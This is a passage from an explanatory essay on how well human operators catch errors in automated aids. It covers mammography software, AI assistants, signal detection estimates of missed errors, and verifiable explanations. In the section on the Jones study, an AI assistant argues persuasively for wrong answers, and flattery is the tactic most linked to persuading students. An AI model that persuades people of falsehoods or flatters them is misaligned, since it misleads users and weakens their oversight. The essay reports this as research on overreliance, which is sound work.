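The main weakness of the comparison is that nobody randomised the readers. The researchers planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results, and they deliberately used different people so that nobody would remember the films. The readers without the tool also did better on the cancers that the tool had marked correctly, where its marks should have helped. That 9-point difference could be chance, but it could also mean that the second group was better, or readier to call women back. If so, a rough correction would take 9 points off the 25-point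 gap for unmarked cancers and leave 16. (The mix of professions doesn't suggest a stronger second group, for what it's worth. Twelve of the 20 readers with the tool were radiologists, against 6 of the 19 without it.)

Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, later reanalysed data that avoid this weakness. The data came from the earlier trial, in which 50 readers each judged 180 cases, 60 of them cancers, once with the tool and once without, in random order. The trial found no significant effect of the tool on average, but the researchers suspected that gains and losses were cancelling out. Using the results without the tool, they rated each cancer's difficulty by the share of readers who missed it, and each reader by the share of cancers the reader called back minus the share of healthy women the reader called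 back.

With the tool, the 44 less discriminating readers caught slightly more of the 45 easier cancers, a gain of 1.6 percentage points. The 6 most discriminating readers caught far fewer of the 15 harder cancers with it, a drop of 14.5 points from about 40 per cent. That is roughly 32 more cancers caught in nearly 2,000 readings, and 13 fewer in about 90. The tool had correctly marked only 4 of the 15 harder cancers, since films that are hard for people tend to be hard for software too. The absence of a mark was therefore least reliable on the films where a good reader's doubts were most useful.

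The finding about the best readers needs some caution. It comes from six people and 15 cancers, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 3.4 to 25.7 points, and the researchers chose the dividing lines after looking at the results. People picked for doing unusually well on one reading will also tend to do a little worse on the next, with or without a tool. Povyakalo and colleagues thought this effect was probably small, because a reader's overall score was only weakly related to the share of cancers they caught.

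Even so, this result is a problem for the common practice of giving the hardest cases to the best people and assuming that the aid can only help them. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than novices did. Here, the best readers seem to have lost the most, perhaps because the aid led them to miss hard cancers that weak readers would have missed anyway.

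### Trust responds only to errors that people notice

Ten of the 20 readers who used the tool in the 2004 study filled in a questionnaire afterwards. The tool had missed two-thirds of the cancers, up from roughly 30 per cent in the earlier trial, but four of the ten thought the proportion was unchanged. Five found its marks more useful than before because there were fewer distracting ones. The tool did make fewer marks, but some of the missing marks should have been on cancers.

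Ten questionnaires are weak evidence, but the reasoning behind them applies widely. People adjust their trust in an aid according to the errors they know about, which are mostly the obvious ones. *Automation Failures on Tasks Easily Performed by Operators Undermine Trust in Automated Aids* (Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson, 2006) describes an experiment in which people looked for targets with the help of an imperfect aid. Failures on easy targets reduced trust the most. People who had met such failures also disagreed with the aid more on difficult targets, where its help would have been useful.

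A natural explanation is that people judge an aid by human standards, so it looks incompetent when it fails at something easy. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written request. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, knowing they would earn 50 cents if it produced the right diagram.

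Average bids fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. But it made little difference where the failures were. People who had seen failures on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average and those who had seen them on hard diagrams bid 25, a gap small enough to be chance. (A separate questionnaire did pick up a slightly larger fall in expectations after easy failures.)

The two results conflict less than they seem to. In the study by Anthis and colleagues, every failure was plain because participants guessed whether each attempt would succeed, saw the outcome and then got a summary of the error rate. If easy failures normally damage trust more because people notice them, the difference should shrink when all failures are equally visible. This is only one possible explanation, since finding targets and drawing diagrams are very different tasks, and the two groups of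 participants were separated by 20 years of experience with computers. If it is correct, an aid that makes only subtle errors should also keep nearly all of its users' trust, however many it makes.

The bids also changed less than the tool's value did. If the tool had kept the same success rate, the chance to use it would have been worth 45 cents after one failure in ten and 25 cents after five, but bids fell by only 6 cents. Participants had to write the request themselves, so doubts about their own skill may have held down the higher bids. Still, their reliance only loosely matched the tool's record, although they had seen every error and been given the percentage.

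Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested what happens when people are not told about an assistant's errors. Students answered 30 tricky two-choice questions, mostly on physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with an assistant running on GPT-4.5, a language model from early 2025. On the first four questions, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The fifth was a question the student was unsure about, and the assistant always argued against the student's answer. The 123 students in one experiment learned the correct answer after each conversation, while the 128 in another did not. The table shows how often the assistant persuaded the student on the fifth question.

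| Assistant's record on the first four questions | Students learned the answers | Students did not learn the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right every time | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Wrong every time | 61% | 89% |

When students did not learn the correct answers, the assistant was no less persuasive after being wrong in four conversations in a row. A third experiment randomly assigned students to learn the answers or not, and confirmed the pattern on questions they had answered correctly and with great confidence. When students learned the answers, the assistant with the good record changed their minds 67 per cent of the time and the one with the bad record 21 per cent. When they did not, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

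Students' trust in the assistant started high and fell only when they found out about mistakes. Jones and colleagues had expected it to start low and grow as the assistant proved reliable. The students had some ability to spot false claims by themselves. In the first conversation, when the assistant disagreed with them on a question they felt sure about, it persuaded them of 84 per cent of true answers and 57 per cent of false ones. In the experiment without answers, they also rated the always-wrong assistant as making more mistakes than the always-right one, but they followed it just as often.

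The setting was artificial, because the researchers had told the model to argue for whichever answer they assigned it, and had picked questions that people often get wrong. A normal aid has no such instructions, but its operator is often in the same position as the students without answers. Someone who uses an aid to draft contracts or screen job applicants may wait months to learn whether its advice was good, or never learn, whereas Bahner's students who had met silent faults in training had the benefit of finding out.

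On the Royal Majesty, the officers took chopping as a sign to distrust the GPS. They may also have learned to assume that the GPS was fine when there was no chopping.

### Language models at work

Most of these experiments used alerts, marks or ratings, which contain little reasoning. A language model can give reasons for its answer. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, some students received only a one-line message naming an answer, while others had a conversation. The message changed 17 per cent of students' confident, correct answers, and the conversation changed 42 per cent. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. Developers commonly train language models on people's approval of the models' answers, which can make wrong answers more convincing.

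Doctors also appear to miss errors in automated advice. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro et al., 2025), primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients in a simulation. Some drafts contained errors, and the doctors often sent these drafts unchanged. In one of the trials that Sánchez reviews, faulty advice from a language model misled physicians even though they had been trained in AI literacy. So a doctor can know that such models make mistakes without knowing which piece of advice is wrong.

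Several of these causes probably combine when operators review drafted text. A doctor who writes a reply has to recall the patient's medicines and history, while a doctor who edits a draft can skip that step and read for tone. If the draft leaves out a warning, nothing on the screen shows that it is missing. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (Van Zyl, 2026) describes the same difficulty with AI scribes, programs that write up consultation notes. Reviews of these programs found missing content, misplaced attributions and subtle inventions, and none of the programs was consistently free of errors. To catch such errors, the clinician has to compare the note with their memory of the conversation, which gets less reliable as the day goes on.

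Doctors can make too little use of a language model's correct advice, as well as trust it too much. In another randomised trial in Sánchez, physicians worked through written cases with or without access to GPT-4, released in 2023. They scored 76 per cent with it and 74 per cent without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92 per cent. The physicians must have passed over much correct advice or never got it from the model, so telling them to be more suspicious would not have helped.

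Together with the trial of faulty advice, this looks more like trouble telling good advice from bad than excessive trust. Doctors followed some advice they should have rejected and did without some they should have used. The evidence is still thin. The GPT-4 trial was the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis that met the review's criteria, and its model is now several generations old. Sánchez also says the evidence that reliance on AI impairs performance comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, which can't establish how large or lasting the effect is.

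### When reliance is reasonable

Relying on an aid is often sensible when it is usually right and checking it takes effort, even though some errors will be missed. Alberdi and colleagues made this point about their own results. A tool that marks most healthy films gives readers little information when it marks something and rather more when it doesn't. In the earlier trial, each set of 60 films had only one or two cancers among the unmarked films, while the new set had 9 cancers among 27 unmarked films. The readers had reasonably learned from the earlier films to treat the absence of marks as strong evidence that a film was healthy, but this was wrong for the new set.

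The prescribing experiment's results allow a rough estimate of how many unsafe medicines prescribers would miss with an alert system. Suppose the system correctly flags 95 of every 100 unsafe medicines and prescribers behave like the students. They would miss about 8 of the 95 flagged medicines and about 4 of the 5 unflagged ones, or about 12 in all. Without alerts, they would miss 49. If they had the alerts but still searched as hard as they did without them, they would miss between 2 and 3 of the unflagged medicines, or about 10 in all.

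All that searching would stop one or two errors for every 100 unsafe medicines, and since most prescriptions are safe, the prescribers would have to spread it over many more patients than that. They could reasonably decide that their time was better spent elsewhere, unless the errors that the aid misses are the lethal ones. (The sum flatters the aid a little. The students had an aid that was wrong for half of their aided patients, and people with a more reliable one may check even less.)

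Results from real screening programmes also support relying on a good aid. Sánchez reports on MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomised more than 100,000 women to AI-supported mammogram reading or standard reading by two people. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44 per cent. Cancers that came to light between screening rounds, which would include many that readers had wrongly passed, were no more common with AI support. Readers did better overall with the aid, although wrong advice may well have misled some of them on some films.

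That is a strong argument for using the aid, but a weaker one for trusting it on a particular film or prescription. Relying on the aid is reasonable to the extent that the operator has a roughly accurate idea of its error rate for the kind of case at hand. The alert system in the illustration is wrong 5 per cent of the time overall. If four of its five misses involve patients with kidney disease, a prescriber on a kidney ward who relies on the overall figure will trust the system too much until somebody reports the outcomes back to the ward.

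## Estimating how many errors a check lets through

The number of errors that get through a check is the number of wrong outputs multiplied by the share that operators miss. That share depends on both how well operators can tell wrong outputs from correct ones (discrimination) and how readily they judge an output to be wrong (their criterion), so an estimate has to separate the two.

### Calculating discrimination

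Psychologists and engineers developed signal detection theory in the 1950s to describe how well people pick out faint signals, such as an aircraft on a radar screen. When an operator checks advice, the signal is a wrong output. The theory assumes that every output arouses some suspicion. Correct outputs arouse varying amounts, because some look odd for harmless reasons, but wrong outputs arouse more on average. The operator challenges an output when the suspicion exceeds a cut-off called the criterion.

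The basic version, which *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) sets out, assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve for right outputs and another of the same width for wrong ones. Discrimination, or d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. Nobody can observe suspicion directly, but two percentages are enough to calculate d′:

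d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-challenge rate)

The false-challenge rate is the share of right outputs that the operator challenges. The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. In most spreadsheets, this function is NORM.S.INV. If d′ is 0, the operator challenges wrong outputs as often as right ones, as with the hourly plot on the Royal Majesty.

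The same formula gives the catch rate for any combination of d′ and false-challenge rate:

| | 1% false challenges | 5% false challenges | 10% false challenges | 20% false challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d′ = 1 | 9% | 26% | 39% | 56% |
| d′ = 1.5 | 20% | 44% | 59% | 74% |
| d′ = 2 | 37% | 64% | 76% | 88% |
| d′ = 3 | 75% | 91% | 96% | 98% |

Operators move along a row when they change their criterion and down a column when they get better information. At a d′ of 1, an operator who wanted to catch 90 per cent of errors would also have to challenge 61 per cent of the correct outputs.

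In the experiment by Park and colleagues, the rates at which readers flagged faulty and clean reasoning give a d′ of about 0.75 for missing steps and 1.5 for contradictions.

These values are rough. Each reader saw only one example, so the percentages combine answers from people with different criteria. Pooling answers this way usually makes d′ too low. Suppose two readers each have a d′ of 2, but one flags 2 per cent of clean reasoning and the other 30 per cent. Their combined percentages give a d′ of about 1.5. Pooling can also hide differences between cases. For left-out steps, d′ was about 1.25 when the verdict matched the collection's label and 0.56 when it did not.

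The calculation can also be used to judge automated checkers. Park and colleagues tested an AI error checker with three prompts. It caught 31 per cent of left-out steps with a generic prompt and 79 per cent with a prompt that described the types of error. It flagged 20 per cent of error-free reasoning with both prompts, so d′ rose from about 0.35 to 1.65. With the third prompt, which targeted left-out steps, the checker caught the most errors but also raised the most false flags, and d′ was only about 1.3.

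Small samples can produce rates of 0 or 100 per cent, where z has no finite value. The usual remedy, which *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) applies, is to replace a count of zero with one half. An operator who catches 10 errors out of 10 then gets a catch rate of 95 per cent, and one who makes no false challenges in 50 right outputs gets a rate of 1 per cent. With only 10 errors, d′ is still imprecise, since catching 9 instead of 10 lowers it by more than a third of a unit.

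### An illustration with 10,000 recommendations

Suppose an aid makes 10,000 recommendations, of which 200 are wrong. Forty of the errors are coarse, with a d′ of 3, and 160 are subtle, with a d′ of 1. At first the operator challenges 5 per cent of the correct recommendations. Most of the operator's challenges are needless, so the operator tires of them and cuts the false-challenge rate to 1 per cent. All these figures are invented, except those calculated from them with the formula.

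| | 5% false challenges | 1% false challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse errors caught, out of 40 | 36 (91%) | 30 (75%) |
| Subtle errors caught, out of 160 | 42 (26%) | 15 (9%) |
| Right recommendations challenged | 490 | 98 |
| All challenges | 568 | 143 |
| Errors that get through | 122 | 155 |

Under the stricter criterion, the operator misses 6 more coarse errors and 27 more subtle ones. The change would probably look like an improvement to the operator, though, because the share of challenges that find an error rises from one in seven to nearly one in three, and the share of recommendations judged correctly rises from 93.9 to 97.5 per cent. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes a related point about evaluations of AI assistance, which often measure only accuracy and agreement with the AI. Two designs can score the same on those measures even if one of them has changed how much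 evidence people require.

If the developer now removes all 40 coarse errors, the aid is better, but the overall catch rate falls from 39 per cent (78 of 200) to 26 per cent (42 of 160) because the errors that were easiest to catch are gone. A manager who watches only the catch rate would conclude that the operators had got worse. The number of missed errors barely changes, from 122 to about 118, because the operators were already catching nearly all of the coarse ones.

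Without the coarse errors, only about one in 13 of the operator's challenges is correct, which gives the operator more reason to stop challenging the aid. If the false-challenge rate then falls to 1 per cent, about 145 errors get through. More errors then reach the customer or patient than originally, even though the aid makes 20 per cent fewer.

By contrast, suppose the original aid keeps all its errors but a better display raises d′ for the subtle ones from 1 to 2. At 5 per cent false challenges, the operator catches 102 of them instead of 42. This calculation assumes bell curves of equal width and a d′ that stays the same when the criterion changes, and neither assumption will hold exactly for real operators. But the calculation is mainly for comparing remedies, and a gain of 60 errors is large enough to matter even if the estimate is quite imprecise.

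### The best criterion

The operator who became stricter was not necessarily wrong to do so. The best criterion depends on how often the aid is wrong and on what each mistake costs. In signal detection theory, an operator should challenge an output when the evidence is at least this many times likelier to come from a wrong output than from a right one:

(right outputs ÷ wrong outputs) × (cost of a false challenge ÷ cost of a missed error)

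If 2 per cent of outputs are wrong, there are 49 right outputs for every wrong one. If a missed error is 20 times as bad as a false challenge, the threshold is 49 ÷ 20, or about 2.5. If the aid improves so that only 1 per cent of outputs are wrong, the threshold rises to about 5. A sensible operator therefore demands stronger evidence before challenging an output as the aid gets better, and lets a larger share of the remaining errors through.

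*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that the best operator working with an aid that flags problems uses a lower criterion when the aid has raised a flag and a higher one when it has not. The film readers who wanted more evidence before calling back women whose films were unmarked were doing roughly this.

### Rare errors

In visual searches, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues first measured this in the laboratory in 2005. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people in the experiment missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent of the images did. Researchers call this the prevalence effect, and they have since found it in searches for letters, driving hazards, weapons in baggage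 and cancers in mammograms.

If discrimination stayed the same, the rise from 7 to 30 per cent means that people's criterion moved by about 0.95 standard deviations. The tired operator's criterion in the illustration moved by less, 0.68, so that shift is plausible.

Training does not seem to protect people from the effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites experiments in which radiologists and airport security officers showed it too. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. Most of the rare targets in those experiments appeared in 2 to 5 per cent of images, about as often as the aid in the illustration is wrong.

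Caruso and colleagues also compared changes in criterion and discrimination. When targets were rare, the criterion was 1.8 between-person standard deviations higher, a very large effect. Discrimination changed by only 0.13, which could easily be chance. The 1.8 is probably too high, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which suggests that studies with weak results may have gone unpublished. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons came with usable data. Still, the direction of the shift was consistent enough that Caruso and colleagues expect to see it in future studies.

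Another possible cause is that people stop searching too soon. The leading account of the effect includes both causes, with one threshold for how much evidence a person needs before calling something a target and another for how long they search before giving up. The distinction matters in practice because a person who looked at the error and dismissed it needs a reason to take weak evidence more seriously, while a person who never reached it needs more time or a procedure that keeps them searching.

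The stable d′ suggests that a shift in criterion is the main cause. If people stopped searching before they reached the target, they would miss clear targets as well as doubtful ones, and we would expect d′ to fall at least somewhat. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* also argues against early stopping, at least for searches in moving displays. But in some tasks people get into the habit of pressing "absent" and answer too quickly. Attempts to slow them down have had mixed results. Caruso and colleagues cite an experiment in which a forced delay reduced the shift in criterion, but *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier series of experiments by Wolfe and colleagues in which slower responses were among the remedies that failed.

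The only remedy in that series that increased the detection of rare targets was to insert short bursts of trials in which targets were common and tell people after each answer whether it was right. This also increased false alarms, as a change of criterion would. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) instead scattered trials with known targets among the ordinary ones. People missed fewer targets without changing their criterion or the number of items they inspected. Eye tracking suggested that they had become better at directing their attention to things that resembled the known targets. The benefit was mostly limited to the kind of target they had practised on.

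Feedback also has a less welcome effect. Caruso and colleagues found that people's criterion shifted more when they learned after every trial whether they had been right, probably because, when targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. In two recent experiments, one on road hazards and one on cancer cells, the effect appeared only with feedback. This complicates the lesson from the experiments on trust, in which students stopped following a bad assistant only after they learned the answers. Feedback exposes the errors of an assistant that is wrong half the time, but when an aid is wrong 2 per cent of the time, the operator mostly learns from feedback that objections are pointless.

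The effect could be weaker when people check AI advice, because checking a drafted letter differs from searching an image and the checkers often get no feedback. Even so, anyone who measures a catch rate in a test where a third of the outputs are wrong should expect a lower rate in daily use.

### When the aid and the operator find the same cases hard

Many organisations justify a check by multiplying the aid's error rate by that of a person working alone. This correctly estimates how often both will be wrong only if the cases that are hard for the aid are no harder than average for the person. For example, if the aid is wrong 5 per cent of the time and the person 25 per cent, the calculation gives 1.25 per cent.

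Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, worked out the correction for mammogram readers with software that marks suspicious areas. For each film showing a cancer, there is some chance, m, that the software fails to mark the cancer and some chance, h, that the reader alone fails to notice it. If neither influences the other, the chance that both fail on that film is m × h. The overall rate of joint failure is the average of m × h over all the films, and the average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance:

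P(both fail) = P(aid fails) × P(operator fails) + cov(m, h)

The covariance measures how much the two chances vary together from case to case. It is positive when the aid and the operator tend to fail on the same cases, and negative when each tends to do well where the other fails.

In this invented example, half of the cases are easy and half are hard, for the aid and the operator alike:

| Cases | Aid fails | Operator alone fails | Both fail |
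|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 1% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Hard half | 9% | 45% | 4.05% |
| All | 5% | 25% | 2.05% |

The true rate of joint failure is 2.05 per cent, compared with the 1.25 per cent found by multiplying the two average rates. The difference is the covariance between the aid's error rate and the operator's miss rate. On hard cases the aid's error rate is 4 points above its average and the operator's miss rate is 20 points above its average, and on easy cases both are below average by the same amounts. The covariance is therefore 4 per cent of 20 per cent, or 0.8 per cent. In 10,000 cases, the operator misses 205 of the aid's errors instead of 125, and nearly all of them are in the hard half.

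A less accurate aid can therefore give better results when combined with an operator. Suppose another aid fails on 20 per cent of the easy cases and only 1 per cent of the hard ones. Its average failure rate is 10.5 per cent, about double that of the first aid. But the operator is good at the easy cases, so the aid and the operator both fail in only about 0.7 per cent of cases. Strigini and colleagues make this point about software that is especially good at finding the cancers that readers tend to miss. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, in *Computer Aided Detection*, cite a similar conclusion from Sorkin and Woods, who used signal detection theory in 1985 to show that tuning a computer as if it worked alone does not always give the best combined result with its user.

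A buyer who compares aids by average accuracy could easily choose the wrong one. The comparison has to include how each aid performs on cases where the buyer's own staff make mistakes.

### When the advice influences the operator

The covariance formula uses the operator's failure rate without the aid, which an organisation often knows from before it bought the aid. The formula is valid only if the operator works through the case first and then treats the aid's output as an addition. Strigini and colleagues doubted that film readers could be relied on to do this, even with instructions, and they saw no way to separate the moment a reader notices something from the moment the reader decides what it means.

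In the prescribing experiment, for example, the students' failure rate without an aid would give too low an estimate, because they missed far more unsafe medicines when the aid was wrong.

Strigini and colleagues therefore proposed a second model, which uses the operator's failure rates with the aid:

P(operator fails) = P(operator fails | aid right) × P(aid right) + P(operator fails | aid fails) × P(aid fails)

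The vertical bar means "given that". Here the operator makes the final decision, so if the operator fails, the system fails. For an aid that makes recommendations, P(operator fails | aid fails) is the share of wrong recommendations that the operator accepts, or 100 per cent minus the catch rate. This share can be higher than the unaided failure rate if wrong advice misleads people, or lower if a strange output makes them look more closely.

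In the example with easy and hard cases, suppose wrong advice raises the operator's failure rate from 5 to 10 per cent on easy cases and from 45 to 70 per cent on hard ones. The aid and the operator then both fail in 3.2 per cent of cases, more than two and a half times the 1.25 per cent that came from multiplying their average failure rates.

Strigini and colleagues gave their own example for cancers, with figures they had made up but considered realistic in size:

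| Cancers | Share in daily use | Aid fails | Reader fails if the aid fails | Reader fails if the aid is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 7% | 18% | 14% |
| Difficult | 10% | 41% | 90% | 40% |

Readers would miss 18.9 per cent of these cancers in daily use. In a trial where 20 per cent of the cancers were difficult, the same readers with the same aid would miss 23.5 per cent. To apply trial results to daily use, a team therefore has to estimate the miss rate for each class of case and weight it by how common that class will be in daily use.

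The example also shows that improving the aid helps most on difficult cancers. Cutting its failures on easy cancers by 90 per cent reduces the readers' misses from 18.9 to 18.7 per cent, even though nine cancers in ten are easy. The same improvement on difficult cancers reduces them to 17.1 per cent, because an aid failure raises the reader's failure rate by 50 percentage points on difficult cancers and only 4 on easy ones. Even a perfect aid would leave 16.6 per cent of the cancers missed, because readers sometimes dismiss a cancer that the aid has marked correctly. Reducing that figure would require improving the readers' skills or changing how they respond to the marks.

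A large difference between the two reader rates doesn't prove that the aid influences readers. If the "difficult" class includes moderately hard cancers that readers and the aid both usually find, and nearly invisible ones that both usually miss, readers will do worse where the aid fails even if they ignore it. Dividing the class more finely would help, but each extra class needs enough cases of its own.

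The rates can also shift when the aid changes. Readers may give less attention to a better aid, or raise their criterion as errors become rarer. Strigini and colleagues consider the model reliable for small changes but less so for large ones. They still prefer it to relying on trials alone, because realistic trials may not be feasible and the model's assumptions are easy to find and question.

### Human oversight and disputed errors

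These methods also have a legal use. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to effectively oversee high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring, but it does not define a catch rate or any other measure of effectiveness. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose assessing oversight with signal detection theory. In their view, oversight can be effective only if people reliably detect errors, which include unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. They suggest studying separately how the task, the system and the person affect the ability to discriminate errors from correct outputs and the criterion for reporting an error.

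Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, give examples of items for an auditor's checklist, such as whether somebody has told the overseer about automation bias and whether there is a stop button. A workplace could satisfy both items even if its operator catches 9 per cent of subtle errors. Measuring how many errors operators catch would expose the problem, but it takes staff who know how to run experiments, and the results may not apply to another workplace or to the next version of the system.

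The calculation also requires knowing which outputs were wrong. People can usually tell whether a drug dose was wrong, but they disagree about what counts as fair, and Langer, Lazar and Baum point out that a system cannot satisfy all the common definitions of fairness at once.

Suppose an operator reviews 1,000 rejections by a hiring aid. By one standard, a rejection is unfair if the aid would have accepted the same application from a man. By another, it is unfair if it depends on a career break, which women take more often. Under each standard, 100 rejections are unfair, but only 40 are unfair under both. The operator applies the first standard, catches 70 of its 100 unfair rejections and challenges 5 per cent of the other 900, for a d′ of 2.2. If 28 of those 70 catches and 3 of the 45 other challenges are unfair by the second standard, an auditor who uses that standard will count 31 catches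 and 84 false challenges, and will calculate a d′ of 0.8 from the same decisions.

Some fairness standards concern the shares of men and women that the aid accepts overall. No single rejection violates such a standard, so an operator who sees one application at a time cannot catch a violation, and d′ has no meaning for this kind of unfairness.

A disagreement about fairness can also look like a difference in suspicion. In *Detecting Gender Discrimination* (2026), a series of studies on how people judge company decisions, the harm done by a discriminatory outcome had little effect on observers' ability to tell discriminatory decisions from fair ones, but a large effect on their criterion. The researchers attributed this to what the observers considered a fair standard for the decision. An employer who saw only the shift in criterion might tell these observers to be less suspicious, when the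 disagreement was about what the company owed its staff.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker accept that an assessor has to choose a standard before measuring anything. It seems best to report that standard with the result, and to calculate d′ under a rival standard too if the choice is controversial.

Noticing an error is also only part of stopping it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that overseers need enough knowledge of the situation, the power to change the outcome, control over their own actions and the intention to reduce the risk. Discrimination and the criterion mainly describe the first. In the illustration with 10,000 recommendations, the operator correctly challenged 78 errors. If a supervisor overruled half of those challenges to keep the work moving, 161 errors would get through instead of 122, but the operator's d′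 would not change.

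## Choosing explanations that help an operator find errors

In the illustration with 10,000 recommendations, a better display let the operator catch 60 more subtle errors. Designers often hope to get such a gain by adding an explanation. An explanation here is anything an aid shows in support of its advice, such as the inputs that counted most, a coloured patch on a scan, a paragraph of reasons or a link to a source. It can expose an error only if the operator can check it against independent knowledge with less effort than redoing the task. Many explanations don't allow this, and some make wrong advice more convincing.

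### Verification cost

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve individual decisions only to the extent that they reduce the time and effort needed to check whether the advice is right. One of their examples is an aid that judges whether a maze has a way through. If it answers only "yes", the operator must either trust it or search the maze. If it also draws the route, the operator can check whether the line crosses a wall. Similarly, solutions to what computer scientists call NP-complete problems can take extremely long to find but are quick to check.

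Arithmetic has problems of this kind too. Suppose an aid reports that 8,633 is not prime. A person working alone might have to try two dozen divisions, from 2 up to 89. If the aid adds that 8,633 = 89 × 97, the person can check the answer with one multiplication. If it adds instead that the last two digits counted most towards its answer, the person still has to do all the divisions. This second explanation could accurately describe how the aid works, a property Fok and Weld call faithfulness. They consider faithfulness much less important than verifiability when somebody has to decide a single case.

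A checkable explanation can still mislead. If the aid had offered 89 × 93, the person would have multiplied them, got 8,277, and might have concluded that 8,633 is prime, even though the aid was right that it isn't. Similarly, a route that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no way through, so an operator who finds the fault still has to search for one. Some answers also have no short proof. If an aid recommends the nearest of three exits and draws only the route to it, the operator learns nothing about the other two. Fok and Weld expect that drawing the shortest route to all three would help, though the operator would still have to trust that each route was the shortest.

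When an explanation allows a full check, even a poor aid can be useful. Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 80 per cent of the time alone and an aid that is right only 10 per cent of the time. If the person can always recognise the aid's right answers, they accept those and solve the other 90 per cent of cases themselves, so they are right 10 + 0.8 × 90 = 82 per cent of the time.

To support their argument, Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the advice. They then looked for complementary performance, meaning that the person and the aid together did better than either alone. All five tasks whose explanations allowed verification showed it. Only three of the other 24 did, and in those three, people also achieved it with just the advice and a confidence score. This split may be too clean, since Fok and Weld did the sorting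 themselves after the results were public, and whether an explanation "allows verification" is partly a matter of opinion.

### When people bother to check

A cheap check is no use if the operator skips it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people weigh costs and benefits, mostly without being aware of it. They can do the task alone, verify the advice or simply accept it, and they compare the effort of each option with what a right answer is worth to them. A rough version of the sum is that a check pays for itself when

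verification cost < share of outputs that are wrong × share of those the check catches × cost of a missed error

Suppose 2 per cent of outputs are wrong, a check catches 90 per cent of them, and each missed error takes two hours to fix. The check then saves an average of 0.02 × 0.9 × 120, or about 2 minutes, of repair time per output. A sensible operator will do the check if it takes 30 seconds and skip it if it takes 10 minutes, even if the procedure requires it.

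On this account, so many experiments found no benefit from explanations because the explanations saved people no work. In one kind of experiment, people answered questions about a passage, and reading the aid's explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage. In another, people estimated the fat or calories in a meal from a photograph, and the aid explained its estimate with figures for each ingredient, which were no easier to judge than the whole plate.

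Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five online experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated aid whose accuracy was usually 80 per cent. Some also saw the aid's route drawn on the maze. Whenever the aid was wrong, the route went through a wall.

On small and medium mazes, the drawn route did not clearly change how often people accepted wrong suggestions. On the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, people with the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions and gave more right answers overall. When the researchers wrote the same route in words (such as "left, up, right"), people did no better than with no explanation, presumably because they had to trace every word on the maze. In a small follow-up, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion.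 People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a right answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

These are some of the best results for explanations, and they show that the habit of accepting wrong advice can be avoided. But the researchers made sure that every wrong answer came with a visibly impossible route, an advantage that real explanations lack. The blue version also requires software that can detect where a route crosses a wall, and such software could reject the answer without involving the operator.

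### Feature weights

A common kind of explanation gives each input a weight, which shows how much that input raised or lowered the result. For a loan application, the weights might show that a high income counted in favour and two late payments counted against. They can reveal that the aid relied on something it should have ignored, such as the applicant's postcode, or on a value the operator knows is wrong. They don't reveal errors caused by information the aid never had, because a missing input has no weight. They also don't reveal that the aid combined sensible inputs in the wrong proportions, unless the operator knows what the proportions should be.

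For text, the equivalent is to highlight the words that most influenced the result. In an example from Fok and Weld, an aid wrongly classifies a film review as positive. The review opens by praising the special effects but ends by calling the film terrible. Highlights can show the reader real words of praise, but the reader has to get to the end to learn that the advice is wrong, and by then they have done the whole task.

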